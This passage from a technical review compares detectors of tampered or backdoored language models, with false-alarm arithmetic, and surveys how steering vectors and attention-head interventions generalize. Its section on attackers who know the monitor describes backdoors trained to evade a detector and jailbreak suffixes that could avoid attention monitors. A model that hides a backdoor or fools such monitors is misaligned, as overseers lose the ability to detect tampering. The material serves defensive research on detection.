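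False alarms matter more when tampering is rare. Suppose 1% of models have been tampered with, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. For 10,000 models, the numbers are:

| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flagged models, 95 (about 16%) have been tampered with. A second check with the same error rates would raise that share to 78%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two monitors that both react to specialized fine-tuning would tend to flag the same clean models.

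Monitoring live inputs is even harder because attacks may be a tiny fraction of traffic. Suppose 100 of a million prompts contain a trigger and the monitor flags them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of the flagged prompts contain a trigger. Such a monitor could still be useful for choosing which prompts to examine more closely, but not for blocking users automatically.

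### Attackers who know the monitor

The figures above come from attacks whose designers mostly weren't trying to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows what a monitor measures can look for a version of the attack that keeps that measurement normal. How much this weakens the attack depends on whether the attack relies on what the monitor measures. If an attack can work through the values while leaving attention unchanged, it can avoid an attention monitor without losing strength. Suppressing the largest contributions to the template tokens stopped most adversarial suffixes, so those attacks would probably become weaker if they had to avoid a monitor of suffix dominance.

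Methods based on weights and activations have the same problem. Zhong and Raghunathan say theirs is not robust against an informed attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to hide from their detector, and the Harry Potter prompts dropped from first place in the detector's ranking to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, and the test covered only one backdoor.

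### Combining checks to cover both routes

| Method | Pattern route | Value route | Constant changes | Triggered changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention similarity (Jin and colleagues) | Directly | Only if later patterns change | Not designed for them | Yes, once the trigger appears |
| Focus scores (Hung and colleagues; Kawasaki and Lee) | Directly | Only if later patterns change | Not designed for them | Tested on injected instructions |
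| Weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Only through what the layers write | Output matrices and MLPs | Absorbed into the normal range | Yes, once the trigger appears |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Through effects on the residual stream | Through effects on the residual stream | Yes | Not tested |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Through effects on the residual stream | Through effects on the residual stream | Learned by the reference model | Yes, with a related prompt |

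Using both activation methods, one for constant changes and the other for conditional ones, would give the best coverage before release. Both use the residual stream, which contains the heads' output, so they can detect changes to either the attention patterns or the values. They can't distinguish between the two, but a defender who only wants to know whether something changed doesn't need them to. A weight comparison that included the query, key and value matrices would fill the gap in *Watch the Weights*. Once the model is in use, monitoring attention and activations could reveal triggers and injected instructions that the audit never tried. Any suspicious phrase would still need a behavioural test.

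None of these studies ran all the methods on the same models, so it is unknown how often such a combination would detect tampering or how often its parts would raise the same false alarm. None of them compared a backdoor planted through queries and keys alone with the same backdoor planted through values and outputs alone. That experiment, with a large set of harmless fine-tuned models for comparison, would measure how often each monitor misses each version of the backdoor.

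## Does the route predict which interventions generalize?

An intervention can generalize to new prompts, longer contexts and other models, and it may or may not leave unrelated abilities intact. The best evidence that the route matters comes from query steering, which damaged other abilities and worked less well on long texts until SKOP limited how it moved attention. For the other cases, most studies either didn't measure attention or didn't test whether it caused the result.

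### New prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that steering vectors often keep working on prompts unlike those used to create them. But for several concepts, a reasonable change in the prompt made them fail.

Steering vectors can also be unreliable on familiar kinds of prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its personality and attitudes. On average, steering strengthened the model's preference for the intended answer, but it weakened it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

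Like the refusal vectors, each vector was an average of many differences. It was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. If half the examples differ in one direction and half in another, the average fits neither half well. Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector.

How the researchers built the vectors mattered less. Seven prompt formats gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the vectors performed about equally well. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also reports that different formats tend to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions.

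Braun and colleagues measured only the residual stream. Steering may have redirected attention on the questions where it backfired, but the MLPs could also have produced a different result from the same steering. Freezing the attention patterns on those questions would help separate the two explanations. The closest evidence on attention comes from jailbreaks, where suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the attention output, but that is a correlation.

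### Changing the state or only the answer

A steering vector may also fail on new prompts because it makes particular answer words more likely without changing the information the model uses to work out its answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* proposes a test for this. An edit changes that information if later steps apply the task's rules to the edited value. The same edit should then lead to different answers when the next step differs.

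Shih and colleagues applied this test to the state-tracking task. Part of each state is easy to read off the list of moves, but one hidden bit depends on the order of the moves. Their edit flipped this bit, and it worked in 80% of cases under the first set of rules and 91% under a second.

Two controls tested whether the edit had simply inserted an answer:

- **Changing the next move:** the researchers kept the edited state but changed the move, so that the correct next state was different. The model's prediction fitted the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 and 68 percentage points under the two sets of rules.
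- **Copying a conflicting run:** they copied the activation from a run that had reached the desired state but was about to continue differently. The model applied its own next move in 80% and 90% of cases, and followed the copied run's continuation in the rest.

The main result and both controls held up in Mistral 7B, but they depended on how the models had learned the task. Models trained to give only the final state stayed at chance, as did models with no training on the task. Only models trained to write out every intermediate state had a state that the researchers could edit in this way.

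Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*, which combine the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. In the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used. The vector therefore did not write the same state directly, though later layers might still have converted it into that state.

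In the two word tasks described earlier, the prompts contained ten examples with shuffled answers. The researchers tried to restore the right behaviour by changing the activation at the last token. The table gives each intervention's effect as a percentage of the effect of replacing the activations at the steered layer and every later layer with those from a correct prompt.

| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
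|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Other task's function vector, same full length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction, same full length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The model's natural activation had almost no effect at that layer, so the function vectors didn't work by recreating it. In Qwen, the other task's vector worked slightly better than the correct task's vector, which means much of the effect wasn't specific to the task. In Llama, only the correct task's vector worked.

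Another test gave the answers arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels' meanings. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meanings 93% of the time and Llama 70%. If the steering vector represented "give the correct answer", its effect should have followed the swap too. It did not, and part of the effect stayed with the same printed label, so the steering failed to generalize to a new answer format.

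*Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that steering can produce activations no real input would, so steering may show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

After an intervention edits a state, the next step can read the new content from the same position as before. The difference between changing a state and changing an answer therefore doesn't match the difference between changing values and changing attention patterns. Shih and colleagues didn't trace which route the function vectors took, and they studied each model on only one word task, chosen because steering worked well on it.

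### Choosing heads by causal tests

Steering might generalize better if it acted only on the components that produce a behaviour. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) collected prompts with contrasting long answers, such as verse and prose. They used patching to estimate how much each attention head contributed to the contrast, then steered the highest-scoring heads. The more common method chooses heads with probes, classifiers that test whether a head's activations contain information about the concept.

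Across three models, three behaviours and many settings, steering attention heads chosen by patching succeeded 40% of the time, compared with at most 34% for heads chosen with probes or at random. Choosing heads by knocking them out did no better than choosing them at random. With well-chosen settings, steering no more than 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except when the goal was to make one of the models refuse.

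On new datasets, the success rate fell to 10–30% for reducing sycophancy, 40–80% for causing refusals and 20–80% for writing in verse. Sycophancy had seemed the easiest to steer, because steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for complete success on the original data. High success on the original data therefore did not reliably predict success on new data. The tests on new datasets used only heads chosen by patching, so it is unclear whether heads chosen by probes would have done worse.

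These experiments don't measure attention patterns, and patching whole head outputs can't separate the effects of attention patterns from those of values. Steering all the heads at once also worked equally well for some models and behaviours. *CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, selects heads by a stricter standard, the probability that a head is both necessary and sufficient for toxic text, but this doesn't show whether a head's effect comes from what it attends to or what it copies either.

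Scoring heads one at a time can also miss how they work together, a problem that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In the state-tracking study, for example, four attention connections together accounted for 69% of the edit's effect under the second set of rules. Of the four, the connection in layer 23 had the smallest effect when blocked alone. But leaving it open while blocking the other three restored nearly half of the effect that blocking all four had removed.

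### Steering only the prompt

Most steering methods add a vector to every token of the prompt and the answer. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer only a few prompt tokens, usually the first two and last two. After the first word of the answer, the vector can influence the model only through attention to the prompt or through words the model has already written. As with KV cache steering, the steered tokens' keys and values both change in later layers.

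Researchers usually train a vector's direction $v$ first and then search for the best strength $\alpha$, which they have to repeat for every vector. Bao and colleagues train both together. One training step changes the steering by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

For a model of width $n$, they derive a rule that keeps all three terms at a useful size as $n$ grows. The strength starts proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and each entry of the direction starts at around $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learning rates for the strength and the direction follow the same proportions, so the product of the two rates doesn't depend on $n$. The remaining constants need tuning only once for a given layer of a model.

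The vectors make a model bring up a concept, such as night-time, while it answers an unrelated request. The table compares prompt-only vectors with vectors applied to every token, both trained by the new method on preferred and less preferred answers. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The last column gives only the score for use of the concept, on maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

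| Model and steering | Steering score | General knowledge | Maths | Concept, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, none | | 54.0% | 79.0% | |
| Gemma 2 2B, every token | 0.77 | 37.8% | 5.6% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompt only | 0.80 | 51.3% | 50.3% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | | 74.0% | 93.0% | |
| Gemma 2 9B, every token | 0.89 | 41.3% | 4.2% | 1.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt only | 0.91 | 56.2% | 66.8% | 0.61 |
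| Qwen2.5-32B, none | | 74.0% | 97.0% | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, every token | 0.98 | 39.2% | 6.9% | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt only | 1.10 | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.02 |

Prompt-only steering was slightly more effective on short prompts and reduced maths performance far less. Some of the remaining loss came from the form of the answer. For example, when steered with a programming concept, a model sometimes wrote Python code that would compute the right number, which the researchers counted as wrong.

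Part of the damage from steering every token came from its strength. At half strength, maths accuracy recovered to 59.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 77.6% in Qwen. But the weaker vectors had little effect when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, scoring 0.17 and 0.14, compared with 0.60 and 0.78 for prompt-only vectors. Prompt-only steering was therefore a better compromise. Asking for the concept in the prompt preserved maths accuracy even better, but hardly worked when the prompt also told the model to avoid the concept.

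On long prompts, the prompt-only vectors lost much of their effect in the Gemma models. This could be dilution, as with a learned prefix, because the four steered tokens share attention with about a thousand others, while the training prompts averaged about 17 tokens. Qwen was much less affected, which Bao and colleagues attribute to its greater capability. They didn't measure attention in the long prompts, so the dilution explanation is untested.

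Bao and colleagues compared attention maps in Gemma 2 2B for one concept (dates and publication details) and one instruction ("How can I make a cake?"). Applying the steering vector to every token made three of the eight heads in layer 11 almost stop attending to the instruction and attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Applying it only to the prompt kept the maps much closer to the original. They suggest that this might explain why prompt-only steering preserves abilities better.

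However, some of this difference follows from the design. Layer 11 is the first layer after the steering, so unsteered tokens still have their original queries and keys there, and the relative weights an unsteered token gives to other unsteered tokens can't change. Maps from later layers would be more informative. The two vectors also pointed in quite different directions, so the maps don't isolate the effect of where they were added. Nobody restored the original patterns to see whether the lost abilities came back.

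The evidence for query steering is causal, because most of the lost ability returned when SKOP protected attention to focus tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* also reports that as few as 250 ordinary prompts were enough to recover much of that ability. Prompts from a single subject area worked about as well as a mixture, so the directions that need protecting seem largely the same across tasks.

### Other models

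A vector made for one model may work in another, as some of the maths vectors did between related versions of Qwen. Whether the same method can produce a working vector in each model is a separate question. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, on 11 tasks including antonyms, capital cities and translation. The table shows how often steering without examples reached a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

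| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Information about a task is sometimes spread across many heads, although work on function vectors usually assumes that a few heads contain most of it. For capital cities in Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector had no effect until it combined the outputs of 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to about half of all heads.

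Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' size, number of heads and other design features but found no clear pattern. They counted how many heads a vector needed but didn't measure where those heads attended. Differences in the route could explain why a method works in one model and fails in another, but they didn't test that.

### Do changes in values generalize better?

The route plausibly does predict which interventions generalize. A constant vector added to every token makes the same contribution through the values whatever the attention pattern, so the prompt's wording and length can't redirect or dilute it in that layer. The effect of query steering, however, depends on the keys of the text present. The long-text results fit this argument, because query steering weakened as the text grew, while vectors added to every token still introduced their concepts at 1,000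 tokens. But those vectors could also act through the MLPs and the unembedding, so their success doesn't show that the effect came through the values.

Adding the same vector can also have different effects on different inputs, as it did on the questions where steering backfired. And when the effect is the same on every input, it occurs on some where it shouldn't. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal reaches 5. Two harmful requests produce signals of 3 and 8, and two harmless ones produce 0 and 4. Adding 2 makes the model refuse the harmful request at 3, but also the harmless one at 4. Any constant large enough to make the model refuse the request at 3 will do this, because adding a constant can't change the order of the signals.

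Refusal steering behaved similarly. The vector that Cheng and colleagues added made the models refuse most harmless requests even with frozen attention patterns, so its effect generalized across requests without distinguishing between them.

Some context-dependent behaviour requires a changed attention pattern, because the model cannot otherwise get the information it needs from the context. In the letter-passing task, patching only the values gave no correct answers, and the risk-taking backdoor stopped working when researchers restored the original queries.

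But interventions that change attention can also be indiscriminate, as the side effects of ROME edits show. An intervention can be selective without changing attention. In *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the added vector depends on how the current activation compares with two sets of reference examples. This method matched or outperformed existing ones on tasks including jailbreaking language models and controlling the style of images.

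Such a method can use only information that has already reached the token it steers. If earlier heads have brought the relevant information there, the intervention can respond to context while every attention pattern stays the same. If that information is elsewhere in the text, a head has to attend to it. The best route therefore depends on where the information is, and neither route generalizes better for every behaviour.

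| Aim | Route to alter or protect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one behaviour to every prompt | Alter values and MLPs | Strong for refusal in three models, little for other behaviours |
| Make the model look up something different | Alter queries or keys | Strong in looped models, limited elsewhere |
| Preserve other abilities during query steering | Protect attention to focus tokens | Strong in two models |
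| Keep query steering effective in long texts | Protect attention to focus tokens | Moderate: one model and one instruction |
| Preserve other abilities during residual-stream steering | Possibly protect attention, by steering only a few prompt tokens | Good that the method helps, weak that attention is the reason |
| Generalize to new prompts or other models | Unknown | No direct test of the route |
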